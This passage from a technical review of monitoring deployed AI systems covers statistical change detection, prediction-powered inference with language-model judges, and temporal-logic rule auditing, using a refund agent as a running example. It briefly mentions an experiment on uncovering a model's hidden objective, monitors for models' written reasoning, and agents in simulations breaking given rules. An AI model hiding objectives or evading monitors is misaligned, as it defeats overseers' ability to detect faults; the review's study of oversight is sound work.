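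Coverage of the whole system is also patchy. Naveed and colleagues found that most monitoring targets the inference layer. No source covers all five layers of a production system, and only eight cover four. Just one looks at edge deployment, in which a model runs on a local device such as a machine's own controller. Only the grey literature covers whether an agent carries out its task properly.

This makes it hard to trace faults that start in one layer and show up in another, such as the refund agent's outdated policy file. In the review, 31 sources report difficulty locating a fault among connected components, more than report any other problem, but only a few offer direct help. Naveed and colleagues also compared the number of sources reporting other problems with the number offering direct help.

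| Problem | Sources that report it | Sources that address at least part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear ownership and lack of skills | 30 | 10 |
| Choosing between trade-offs, such as coverage and cost | 19 | 9 |
| Missing ground truth | 15 | 8 |
| Adapting monitors to a particular use | 13 | 6 |
| Linking technical measures to business results | 10 | 3 |
| Telling real drift from normal variation | 9 | 18 |
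| Cost of monitoring | 8 | 14 |
| Making results clear enough to act on | 8 | 30 |

These numbers may overstate how well the problems are addressed, because a source counts if it tackles any aspect of a problem, and vendors are likely to describe their products as helpful. Nirujan and colleagues found that poorly tuned monitors produce many alarms with little guidance on what they mean, even though the last row makes this problem look solved. Some teams respond by ignoring the monitor or switching it off.

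Automation follows the same pattern. People still choose most of the metrics and do most of the investigation, while software runs most of the detection and sends the alerts. Most automated responses are either guardrails, which block or mask unacceptable output, or retraining, which updates the model on newer data. Software can trigger either before anyone has identified the cause of the problem, so the response may be useless. For example, retraining the refund agent's model would not remove the old policy file.

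To measure how well a monitor diagnoses faults, Naveed and colleagues recommend deliberately corrupting data, disabling a component or making an agent use the wrong tool, then checking whether the monitor identifies the right component and how long it takes. They would also test combinations of faults, since a monitor that can trace each fault alone may fail when two occur together.

Auditors have few records to work with. Nirujan and colleagues cite a study of 85 open-source projects that use software libraries for fairness, privacy or explaining a model's decisions. The developers mostly logged ordinary technical data, such as training metrics, and rarely kept fairness measures or results for particular groups. An auditor checking for discrimination a year later would have little to examine. Another study, of 53,925 open-source projects, found that developers adopted simple experiment-tracking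 tools much more readily than tools for monitoring drift. Commercial systems may be better equipped, but few outsiders can examine them.

### Why the gap persists

The most basic obstacle is missing ground truth, without which researchers cannot measure a monitor's recall. Recorded outcomes can also mislead if people act on the system's output, because each case they prevent looks like a false alarm. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 60 of them would do so without treatment. If doctors act on the warnings and prevent 40 of those cases, the records show 20 correct warnings and 80 apparent false alarms. Precision appears to be 20%, although the model was right about 60 patients.

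Leaving some patients untreated for comparison would often be unethical, even though it would solve the statistical problem, so the usual alternative is a substitute for the ground truth. Nirujan and colleagues describe Assess-AI, a registry in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports so that hospitals can compare them with the output of their imaging AI. But the extracted diagnoses contain errors too. If the language model misread 5% of the reports, even a perfect imaging system would seem wrong about 5% of the time.

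Researchers also have trouble getting data from live systems. The records belong to companies, and they may be split among several companies. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which several teams tried to discover the hidden objective of a model that was not in live use. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. Even when a company shares data with some researchers, others usually can't repeat their work. Of the 24 offline or controlled evaluations in Naveed and colleagues' 2026 review, 11 used data that are not public.

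Privacy is one reason companies withhold the records. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing. Removing names doesn't always help, since the time and details of an agent's actions may identify its user. A company can publish summaries instead, but these lose the information needed for an evaluation. For example, knowing that 3% of conversations concerned refunds doesn't tell an evaluator whether any of the refunds were wrong.

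Even with full access, results from one system may not apply to another. The error that matters for a refund agent is a payment outside the policy, while for a treatment recommender it may be a missed drug interaction, so a monitor tuned to one is of little use for the other. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that teams calculate their metrics in so many different ways that it is hard to build a common monitoring tool. Studies that use different measures are equally hard to combine.

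Technology can also change faster than researchers can study it. A participant told NIST that a field study can take months to get approved, even when it is exempt from the full ethics review for research on people. If the vendor replaces the model in the meantime, the researchers may be testing a monitor whose baseline describes the old one. Rao and colleagues' review includes papers only up to June 2025, nine months before they published it.

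Careful monitoring is also expensive. If a person took two minutes to check each of the refund agent's 1,000 daily decisions, the retailer would need more than four full-time reviewers. Checking a random 5% would take far less time, but the reviewers would see only about one in 20 of the rare errors. Agents add to the work because each task leaves many steps to read. For models that write out their reasoning, Rao and colleagues cite a "monitorability tax", under which a developer accepts a slightly weaker or more expensive model to keep the reasoning useful to a monitor.

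Finally, companies have little to gain from paying these costs and publishing the results. Customers may not want to pay extra for monitoring. A published false-alarm rate could help competitors win sales, and a record of errors could help someone who wants to sue. The benefits of openness go mostly to other companies and the public. Participants in NIST's workshops reported a lack of incentives to disclose incidents.

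In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. They compared research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with research by six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on pre-release work, such as alignment and testing, and gave less attention to problems in deployment, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers more access to data from deployed systems.

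However, publications are an imperfect guide to what companies do. A developer may test its monitors on live traffic every week and keep the results private, perhaps with good reason, since a list of what a monitor misses would help an attacker. The gap in published evidence is therefore probably wider than the gap in practice, but nobody outside these companies can say by how much.

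## What statistical theory says can be detected, and how fast

Even if companies published everything they know about their monitors, there would still be limits on what monitors can detect, because failure rates vary by chance. A monitor needs enough evidence to distinguish a real rise from chance variation, and statistical theory gives fairly exact figures for how much. Most of the theory concerns labelled cases, which somebody has checked to see whether the system was right, for example by comparing a refund with the policy. A false alarm here means an alarm about the whole system when its failure rate has not risen, not a flag on one harmless case.

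### Why repeating an ordinary test causes false alarms

Suppose the retailer's staff test every morning, at the standard 5% significance level, whether the previous day's refund decisions contained more errors than usual. Even if the agent's error rate has not changed, each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. Over 30 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

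Testing all the data since launch, instead of each day's data separately, slows the buildup of false alarms but doesn't stop it. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated 1,000 streams of random data in which nothing changed, and repeatedly checked an ordinary confidence bound with a nominal error rate of 10% along each stream. The bound kept to that rate at any single check, but the share of streams in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%. If the checks never stop, such a bound is certain to give a false alarm eventually.

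One correction is to divide the permitted error among the tests. Thirty tests at 0.17% each keep the total at about 5%. For monitoring with no end date, the shares have to keep shrinking. Under one schedule that Podkopaev and Ramdas tried, test number i gets a fraction 6/(π²i²) of the total. The 365th daily test would then raise an alarm only if the evidence had less than a one-in-four-million chance of arising by luck. This method keeps false alarms within the limit, but it is stricter than necessary because it ignores how much the tests overlap.

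### Betting scores and cumulative sums

A better approach treats monitoring as a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, case by case, that the agent is worse than it should be. A healthy agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, and she suspects that the rate is now 2%. After each labelled case x, she multiplies her money by the probability of that result at a 2% failure rate (p₁) and divides by its probability at 1% (p₀):

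M_t = M_{t−1} × p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t)

A wrong decision doubles her money (0.02/0.01), and a correct one costs her about 1% of it (0.98/0.99). If the agent is healthy the bet is fair, since 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, so she cannot expect to get rich. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the chance that she ever does:

P(M_t ≥ c at any time t) ≤ 1/c

An alarm set at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding while the agent is healthy. This guarantee holds even if staff check the results after every case, stop early or continue after a near miss. Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid.

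The trouble with this particular bet is that the gambler loses money while all is well. After 10,000 healthy cases she would typically have about e⁻³¹ dollars. If the failure rate then doubled, she would need some 8,000 further cases just to get back to $1. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954, solves this by topping her up to a dollar whenever she falls below it. In logarithms, the score is

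S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln[p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t)])

Each wrong decision adds 0.69 to the score and each correct one subtracts about 0.01. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold h. Because of the top-ups, even a healthy agent will eventually set it off, so the guarantee is weaker and says only that false alarms are at least eʰ cases apart on average. This follows from a theorem Lorden published in 1971, which Podkopaev and Ramdas also use to turn their test into a detector of changes.

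### How long detection takes

The threshold also determines the detection delay. After the failure rate rises, the score climbs by a certain average amount per case, so the delay is roughly the threshold divided by that amount:

delay ≈ ln(cases between false alarms) / information per case

information per case = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

In this second formula, p₀ and p₁ are the failure rates before and after the change. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the information is 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0102, or about 0.0039. If the retailer tolerates one false alarm per million cases, the threshold is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, and the delay is 13.8/0.0039, or about 3,500 labelled cases. That takes about 35 days at 100 labels a day, but less than an hour at 100,000 a day.

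Detection speed depends heavily on the size of the change. The figures below start from a 1% failure rate and assume a test tuned to the change that actually happens.

| New failure rate | Information per case | Labelled cases needed | Time at 100 labels a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 0.00019 | 73,000 | 2 years |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 3,500 | 35 days |
| 5% | 0.041 | 330 | 3 to 4 days |
| 10% | 0.14 | 100 | 1 day |

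A rise one-fifth as large takes about 20 times as long to detect. Methods that don't require the failure rates in advance follow the same pattern. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows that the expected delay of its method is shorter for larger rises in risk.

Tolerating more false alarms shortens the detection delay only modestly, because the delay depends on the logarithm of their frequency. At 100 labels a day, one false alarm per million cases means one every 27 years. If the retailer accepted one a year, the delay would fall from 35 days to 27. Doubling the number of labels instead would cut it to about 18 days.

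Labeling is therefore often the bottleneck. The refund agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, and a computer could update the score for all of them in well under a second. But at two minutes per check, 100 labels take a reviewer more than three hours. Over the 35 days it takes to detect the change, the agent would make about 350 more wrong decisions than usual. If the ground truth is known only when the parcel arrives, those two weeks add to the delay.

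### When the normal failure rate is unknown

The calculation assumes that the retailer knows both the normal failure rate and the new one. Podkopaev and Ramdas drop both assumptions. Before launch, the operator labels a sample of cases and computes an upper confidence bound U on the normal risk, which is the average loss per case (for simple right-or-wrong decisions, the failure rate). After launch, the operator keeps updating a lower confidence bound L_t on the current risk, using a method that stays valid however often anyone looks. The alarm sounds when

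L_t > U + tolerance

The tolerance is the increase the operator will accept. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee requires independent cases and losses within a fixed range, but the data may change in any way over time.

This generality makes small changes harder to find. In one simulation, the upper bound from 1,000 labelled cases was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk. With a 5-point tolerance, the test could not reliably detect a rise of less than about 7.5 points, however many live labels it received. A larger labelled sample before launch would narrow the 2.5-point gap.

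When the data may keep drifting, the test also tracks the average risk since monitoring began, which dilutes a late change. Suppose the agent runs for 10,000 labelled cases at a 1% failure rate, which then rises to 2%. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the average passes 1.5% only after another 10,000 cases, and detecting the increase with confidence takes still more. An operator could restart the test periodically, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

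*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) bets on ranks instead of failure rates. It measures how far each prediction was from the truth and ranks that error against errors from an earlier period. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. A gambler can bet that large errors will become more common. With one of the bets the paper uses, an error among the largest 2% multiplies her money by about 1.5, while one of the smallest errors loses her almost half of it.

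WATCH is also designed to avoid alarms about harmless change. A second test uses only the inputs, and when it detects a new mix of cases, WATCH reweights the earlier errors to match. For example, if the retailer starts selling more shoes, past errors on shoe refunds would count for more. An alarm from the main test alone suggests that the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed. An alarm from both tests suggests that the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to help.

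Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on three stored datasets, covering medical spending, bike hire and superconductors, with 200 random runs each. When they limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, WATCH detected harmful changes after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases, while the comparable method from Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537, 603 and 803. When they set a limit on the average time between false alarms instead, the gap was much smaller, with WATCH needing 102, 156 and 143 cases and the other method 111, 154 and 193. WATCH's large advantage therefore appears mainly under the stricter guarantee. WATCH also needs the true answer for every case it ranks, so it doesn't remove the label bottleneck.

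The first four versions of the WATCH paper also contained an incorrect theorem. The fifth version gives a three-case counterexample and adds the missing condition on how each new case may depend on the order of earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues say the correction does not affect their experiments.

### Auditing as the monitoring of constraints

Auditors could use the same tests. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating an audit as statistical monitoring of whether a system breaks its constraints. Fairness, safety or compliance would each become a measurable risk with a limit, and the auditor would keep estimating the chance that the system exceeds that limit. An anytime-valid test suits this because an auditor could examine the record at any time without invalidating the result.

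Someone still has to choose which constraint the audit should test, and more data would not settle that choice. Vadlamani and colleagues discuss COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score implied the same chance of reoffending in each. Both claims can be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend and 200 of 1,000 in another. The tool flags 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second, and 60% of those flagged in each group reoffend. It has then wrongly flagged 200 of the 500 people in the first group who did not reoffend (40%), but only 80 of 800 in the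 second (10%).

Constraints on small groups also take longer to check. If one customer in 20 writes in broken English, 100 random labels a day include about five from that group. Detecting a rise in its failure rate from 1% to 2% would take about 700 days, unless the retailer deliberately labelled more of those customers' cases. The number of constraints has a smaller effect. Monitoring 20 constraints instead of one, with the same overall frequency of false alarms, adds ln(20), or 3.0, to each threshold and lengthens the delay by only about a fifth.

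Vadlamani and colleagues present no new experiments in their position paper, and they acknowledge that safety in particular lacks agreed definitions that could be monitored. They also don't specify who holds the labels. A company that chooses which cases to label, or who labels them, can influence a test's result even if the test is statistically sound.

### What cannot be learned without labels

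Operators can track drift without labels, but input drift neither implies nor excludes a fall in accuracy.

If the retailer shortens its return period but the requests and the agent's answers keep their old pattern, a monitor that sees only inputs and outputs is as likely to raise an alarm after the change as before it. Better software or more data cannot raise its chance of detecting this kind of failure above its chance of a false alarm.

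A large change in the inputs can also be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe two well-separated classes whose proportions change from 70:30 to 30:70. The inputs look very different afterwards, but a good classifier still tells the classes apart. They also gave distorted images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones. Only moving the digit within the frame consistently raised the error rate enough to trigger the alarm, although to a person it looks like the mildest distortion.

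Some methods work without labels by assuming, for instance, that the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, note that such assumptions are hard to verify. In their test with increasingly noisy images, a method without labels never raised an alarm during the period they studied, even though the risk had passed the limit. An operator can still use drift as a reason to label more cases, since a sudden change in the inputs is easy to detect and worth investigating.

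### Outcomes hidden by the system's own decisions

As with blocked refunds, the true outcome of a rejected loan application stays hidden, because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose its model approves 8,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 240 of those approved (3%) default. If the bank had lent to everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2.4%, if all the rejected applicants had repaid, to 22.4%, if none had. More data of the same kind would not narrow that range.

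These gaps can make a worsening model look better. If the bank approves only its safest 6,000 applicants next year, defaults will probably fall even if the model has become worse at ranking applicants. If the bank then retrains the model on approved borrowers only, the training data will leave out the people the old model rejected, and the new model may repeat the same mistakes about them.

A partial remedy is to make some decisions at random. Suppose a check blocks 50 suspicious refunds a day. The retailer could let through a random 5% of those below, say, $100, which gives about 75 outcomes a month if most of the blocked refunds are that small. If 30 of the 75 are invalid, the check's precision on small refunds is about 40%, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of nearly 6 percentage points. To estimate a total for all small refunds, the retailer would count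 each released case 20 times, because it represents 20 flagged cases.

In this example, the remedy costs at most $3,000 a month in invalid refunds, which a retailer might accept. A bank might lend small sums to a few rejected applicants for the same reason. The remedy is rarely acceptable where a wrong decision could injure someone, so the range of uncertainty stays wide in those cases. Human reviewers can judge the blocked cases instead, but a reviewer who has already seen the system's decision may defer to it.

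### Prediction-powered inference

If true labels are scarce and automated judgements are cheap, the obvious step is to combine them. Prediction-powered inference is the first of the four hybrid methods, and it joins human labels with an automated judge. The judge grades a large number of cases, and people label a small random sample that the judge has also graded. The estimate is

judge's mean over all cases + mean of (human label − judge's label) over the labelled sample

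Suppose the judge marks 12.0% of 100,000 refund decisions as wrong. Staff label 1,000 decisions and find 98 wrong, while the judge had marked 117 of the same 1,000. The judge overcounts by 1.9 percentage points on this sample, so the estimated error rate is 12.0 − 1.9 = 10.1%.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the labelled sample measures the judge's average error. A poor judge makes the result noisier instead. With N judged cases and n labelled ones, the squared standard error is approximately

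Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n

With 100,000 judged cases, the first term is tiny, so the precision depends almost entirely on how often the judge disagrees with the human labels. Suppose 10% of decisions are wrong and the judge disagrees with the human labels on 2% of cases, split evenly between missed errors and false alarms. The standard error from 1,000 labels alone is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. Adding the judge reduces it to √(0.09/100,000 + 0.02/1,000), or 0.46 points. Matching that precision with labels alone would take about 4,300 cases.

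Now suppose that only 2% of decisions are wrong and the judge still disagrees with the human labels on 2% of cases. Labels alone give a standard error of 0.44 points, and adding the 100,000 judged cases gives 0.45, so the judge does not improve the estimate. A 2% disagreement rate here means that the judge misses half of all errors and that half of the decisions it flags are correct. A judge that approved every decision would have the same disagreement rate.

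Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this weakness by giving the judge a weight λ:

mean human label + λ × (judge's mean over all cases − judge's mean over the labelled sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues give the weight that minimises the variance for their version of the method:

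λ = Cov(human, judge) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(judge)]

The covariance in the numerator measures how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) relates the best weight to the correlation between the two sets of labels. For the refund examples, the best weights are about 0.88 and 0.48.

| | 10% of decisions wrong | 2% of decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|
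| Share of errors that the judge catches | 90% | 50% |
| Standard error, labels alone | 0.95 points | 0.44 points |
| Standard error, original method | 0.46 points | 0.45 points |
| Standard error, best weight | 0.44 points | 0.39 points |

In the second case, tuning the weight gives a small gain, equivalent to about 300 extra labels, where the untuned method gives none. In practice the operator has to estimate the weight from data, so the gain may be smaller. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that tuning is essentially never worse than using labels alone, though their guarantees are for large samples.

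Changing the weight can't fix the method if the labelled sample doesn't represent the cases the judge grades. Staff who label only customer complaints, or a bank that has labels only for approved borrowers, would correct the judge by the wrong amount. So would the retailer if it kept using last spring's labels after the vendor had updated the judge. Continuous monitoring therefore requires regularly labelling new, randomly chosen cases.

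### Experiments with language models as judges

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) used the method at Amazon to evaluate a change to product search before its launch. The search served an Indian shopping application whose customers often mix Hindi and English in one query. The team had a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, rewrite queries in plain English, and wanted to compare two versions of its instructions with the existing search. For each version, they estimated precision at K, the share of the top K results that are relevant to the query.

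People labelled the results for 100 of 8,500 sampled production queries, and a language model judged the other 8,400. The labelling took two hours of expert time, according to *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026), a shorter account of the same work. The method ranked the first rewriting version best, the second next and the existing search last. A later A/B test, which showed different versions to different live customers, agreed with this ranking, and the first version raised daily sales by about 4%.

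This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison of three versions, and a random guess would pick the best one a third of the time. On the 100 human labels alone, the first version already scored higher than the existing search, with 65.7% of its top four results relevant against 61.1%, so it is hard to tell how much the judge contributed. Divekar reports that the judge alone could not separate the versions because it overrated them all by similar amounts. Equal overrating would preserve the differences between versions, so the judge probably obscured those differences as well.

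The team also ran a controlled test on ESCI, a public set of shopping queries with human-labelled results. With 30 labelled queries alone, the standard error for precision in the top four results was 4.45 percentage points. Adding 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet cut it by 21%, to 3.50, and cost $946. With Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, the standard error was 3.86 and the cost was $79.

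The longer paper is inconsistent about this result. Its text also gives 3.50 for Sonnet, but a table comparing different numbers of judged queries gives 4.45 at 60,000, which is no improvement, and 3.45 at only 300. In theory, extra judged queries should not make a well-tuned estimate worse, so much of the variation may be noise. The plots in the longer paper are based on 50 random draws of the labelled sample. If the table is too, each standard error is itself uncertain by about 10%, and the 21% reduction could be partly luck.

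Zhang and colleagues applied the method to monitoring over time by combining it with the confidence bounds of Podkopaev and Ramdas, so the lower bound on current risk draws on both human and automated labels. At each step, the monitor received one case with a true label and 15 without. They tuned the weight using only data from earlier steps, which keeps the limit on false alarms valid.

In their language-model test, they monitored a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions from established benchmarks. From step 200 they introduced questions that a larger model had also failed to answer. The average risk passed the permitted level at step 280. A monitor that used only true labels raised the alarm at about step 530, a delay of about 250 steps. The combined monitor raised it at about step 500, a delay of about 220.

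Better judges led to earlier alarms. With the tuned weight, the average alarm came at step 509 when a small model supplied the labels and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did. Tuning the weight saved 11 to 21 steps over a fixed weight of 1 and helped the weaker judges most. In a separate run without any harmful change, the false alarm rate stayed below the 15% target. Most of the experiments, however, allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Many operators would want a stricter limit, which would delay real alarms.

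Neither team used prediction-powered inference to monitor a live system. Amazon's team computed its estimates from stored queries, and only the A/B test that followed involved live customers. Zhang and colleagues built their streams from benchmarks, so every true label was available at once.

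## Experiments that combine language models with formal rules

Prediction-powered inference estimates how often a system goes wrong, but it doesn't show whether the retailer's agent followed the right sequence of steps for a particular order. To check this, researchers have combined language models with formal logic. The language model identifies events in the messy text of a conversation or log, and a small program then checks whether their sequence breaks a rule.

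The most fully described example of this approach is TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), a family of algorithms by Alamdari and colleagues. The operator writes each rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language from 1977 for rules about the order of events. LTL adds a few words about time to "and", "or" and "not". "Next" refers to the following step, "until" requires one thing to stay true up to the moment another happens, and "eventually" and "always" mean roughly what they do in English.

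Events enter the logic as labels, which are true-or-false statements such as "paid" or "shipped". The labeller that assigns them can be a language model but doesn't have to be. The retailer could take "paid" from the payment service's records and use a language model only for events that appear in free text. TRAC needs only black-box access to the system it checks.

### Monitors and log auditors

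Alamdari and colleagues define their terms mathematically. Let I be the set of possible inputs to a system, O the set of possible outputs and V the set of possible verdicts. An assessment property is a function

f : (I × O)⁺ → V

which gives a verdict on any non-empty sequence of input-output pairs. A monitor is a program that computes f, so after each step it gives a verdict on everything up to that point. A log auditor takes a stored record of pairs p₁ to pₙ and computes the verdict at every point along it:

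f′(p₁, …, pₙ) = (f(p₁), f(p₁, p₂), …, f(p₁, …, pₙ))

Any monitor can therefore audit a log. The auditor runs the monitor on the first entry, then on the first two, and so on to the end, recording each verdict. The retailer could use the same rule to hold back parcels today and to check last year's orders.

This definition covers only the calculation. The verdict at step 5 depends only on steps 1 to 5, but a human auditor could use later evidence, such as a bank's reversal of a payment.

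### A shipping rule, step by step

One of the example rules in the paper is that a customer-service agent must not ship a product until payment is confirmed. In LTL this becomes

(not shipped) until paid

TRAC checks the rule by progression, which rewrites it after every step so that it states only what the rest of the record must satisfy. For "until", the rewriting works as follows, where prg means "progress using this step's labels":

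prg(A until B) = prg(B) or [prg(A) and (A until B)]

In words, either B happens now, or A holds now and the same rule applies from the next step. Labels that are present become "true", and absent ones become "false". The table shows what can happen to an order that has not yet been paid for or shipped.

| This step's labels | Calculation | What remains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | false or [true and rule] | The same rule | Not violated or satisfied yet |
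| Paid | true or [true and rule] | True | Satisfied |
| Shipped | false or [false and rule] | False | Violated |

The first verdict can still change, but the last two are final. Once the customer has paid, nothing later can break this rule, and once an unpaid parcel has left, a later payment can't undo the violation.

The calculation gives "true" if both labels are present in the same step. If the log grouped events by day, the check would therefore pass a parcel that left at nine in the morning even though the payment arrived at four in the afternoon. LTL also has no variables for individual orders, so the retailer would have to run one copy of the rule per order. Otherwise, one customer's payment would satisfy the rule for everyone's parcels.

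TRAC also stores a witness, which lists the steps at which the rule changed and the inputs, outputs and labels at each one. If a customer disputed an order, the witness would show which message the labeller had taken for a payment. Because TRAC keeps every rule separate, an operator can add or remove one without rebuilding the rest.

### Rules that never get a final verdict

The rule that every valid invoice must eventually be paid looks just as simple. In LTL it is

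always (invoice implies eventually paid)

Two more rewriting rules apply here. "Always A" becomes prg(A) and always A, while "eventually A" becomes prg(A) or eventually A. After an invoice arrives without a payment, what remains is

(eventually paid) and always (invoice implies eventually paid)

The formula stays the same for as long as nothing happens, even if that is a year. It can't become false, because the payment might come tomorrow. When the payment comes, the first part drops away and leaves the original rule. The rule can't become true, because another invoice might arrive and go unpaid. An auditor with ten years of records and 400 unpaid invoices would therefore get the same open verdict as one whose client had always paid on the day.

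If each invoice gets its own copy of the rule, "This invoice is eventually paid" is satisfied on payment, but an unpaid invoice still never counts as a violation.

A deadline lets a monitor detect that a required action has not happened. For example, a rule may require payment within three steps of the invoice. If payment doesn't come with the invoice, the remaining formula requires it within two steps of the next step, then within one step, then immediately. If the third step after the invoice also passes without payment, the formula becomes false and the violation is final. One rule in the TRAC experiments lets an agent in a simulated kitchen take a knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps.

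LTL counts steps instead of days, and if each log entry is a step, three steps may last only three seconds. The retailer could have a calendar program add the label "overdue" on day 30 and then use the rule "(not overdue) until paid", which has the same form as the shipping rule. Someone still has to choose the deadline. For example, a monitor can't definitively report a violation of the AI Act's duty to warn of risks "without undue delay" until someone sets a specific time limit.

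### What happens when the labeller is wrong

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound, provided that its labeller never assigns a wrong label and never misses a relevant one. Soundness here means that if TRAC reports a violation, no continuation of the record could satisfy the rule, and if it reports that the record has satisfied the rule, no continuation could violate it.

Even with perfect labels, TRAC may leave open a verdict that is already logically determined. Suppose the retailer combines two rules in one formula, "eventually send a refund together with a receipt" and "never send a refund". No record can satisfy both, so the correct verdict is "violated" from the start. Progression evaluates the formula one step at a time and leaves it open until a refund goes out. Alamdari and colleagues cite an argument that such cases rarely occur in real rules.

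Labelling errors are a more practical worry because they carry through the logic into the verdict. If the labeller misses a payment, TRAC will report a violation when the parcel leaves. If it labels "I'll pay tomorrow" as a confirmed payment, TRAC will treat the rule as satisfied and miss a parcel sent without payment. If the labeller makes that second mistake on 2% of messages, errors are independent, and a customer sends ten messages before paying, the chance of at least one false payment label is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. TRAC could then miss a parcel sent before the customer pays.

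In basic TRAC, such an error is permanent. A variant, TRAC with reset, restarts the rule after every final verdict so it can keep counting violations. But restarting can also cause errors. If "paid" is true only at the moment of payment, the shipping rule is satisfied then and restarts, so when the paid-for parcel ships, it looks like one shipped before payment. Keeping "paid" true after payment would avoid this.

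The retailer could estimate the labeller's error rate from a random sample of human labels, as in prediction-powered inference, but that would not show which verdicts were wrong.

### Tests against automated judges

Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with automated judges on records from three simulated environments. In the first, agents planned the delivery of 20 packages by truck under 27 rules, such as "package2 should be delivered before package1". In the second, they cooked a meal under four rules, and in the third, they did a school science task with a thermometer under five rules. Several language models acted as the agents. They were given the rules but sometimes broke them.

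There were four ways of auditing the records:

- A language model judged the record from the rules in plain English.
- A language model did the same with examples of compliance and violation for each rule.
- A language model also received the correct labels for every step.
- A language model only labelled events, and TRAC with reset gave the verdicts.

The researchers scored each one over 40 runs by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

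F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect auditor scores 1. The refund monitor with 80% recall and 25% precision would score about 0.38.

TRAC scored highest in all three environments. Even with the small model Qwen 2.5 7B as its labeller, it did better than the largest models acting as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. A retailer might therefore get better audits from a cheap model and a short program than from an expensive model alone. Giving the judges the correct labels did not reliably improve their results, which suggests that their errors came mainly from working out the order of events.

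Six models used as labellers got 98–99% of labels right in the science task and 87–99% in the kitchen, but only 77–79% with the trucks. Alamdari and colleagues describe the models as highly effective at labelling, which is hard to reconcile with errors on more than one label in five. The smallest model did about as well with the trucks as the largest, so a better model might not help. The truck task may be harder because its rules depend on which storage areas are free, which depends on every earlier loading and unloading.

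### Does the ground truth favour TRAC?

The ground truth in these tests came from TRAC with reset, using perfect labels from purpose-built programs, so the method was evaluated against a standard it had helped to produce.

This is less circular than it sounds, because if everyone agrees on what a rule means and which events occurred, any correct program would give the same verdict. But the meaning of the rules is open to doubt, because the judges read them in English, while the researchers had translated them into LTL, by hand in two of the three environments.

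The reset also affects which answers count as correct. One of the science rules is "You must not look around twice in a row". If an agent looks around three times in a row, a sensible reader would count the second and third looks as violations. Under a direct translation of the rule, TRAC flags the second look, resets, and treats the third as a first, so a judge that flagged both would lose marks for a false alarm. Such cases may be too rare to explain TRAC's lead, but having human auditors independently grade a sample of the records would have shown whether they do.

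A separate experiment avoids this problem, because the models only had to decide whether a complete record met a rule. The researchers generated records of random events, such as a red oval with the number 19 beside a deer. Half the records met the rule, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The simple rule required event A to occur and event B to follow later. The complex rule was a 16-branch tree of alternative sequences.

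The gap between the relevant events ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. On the simple rule, smaller models began to lose accuracy at a gap of about 10 and fell nearly to chance, while the most capable models stayed accurate. On the complex rule, the most capable models lost accuracy too. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20 and as each step described more objects. Rewriting the rules in more precise English or adding the LTL formula did not reliably help.

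The test of many complex rules is flawed because the gaps changed along with the number of rules. The gaps averaged about 23 steps with one rule, 117 with five, 91 with ten and 40 with 20, so some of the early fall in accuracy may come from longer gaps. A 16-branch rule is also more elaborate than most company policies.

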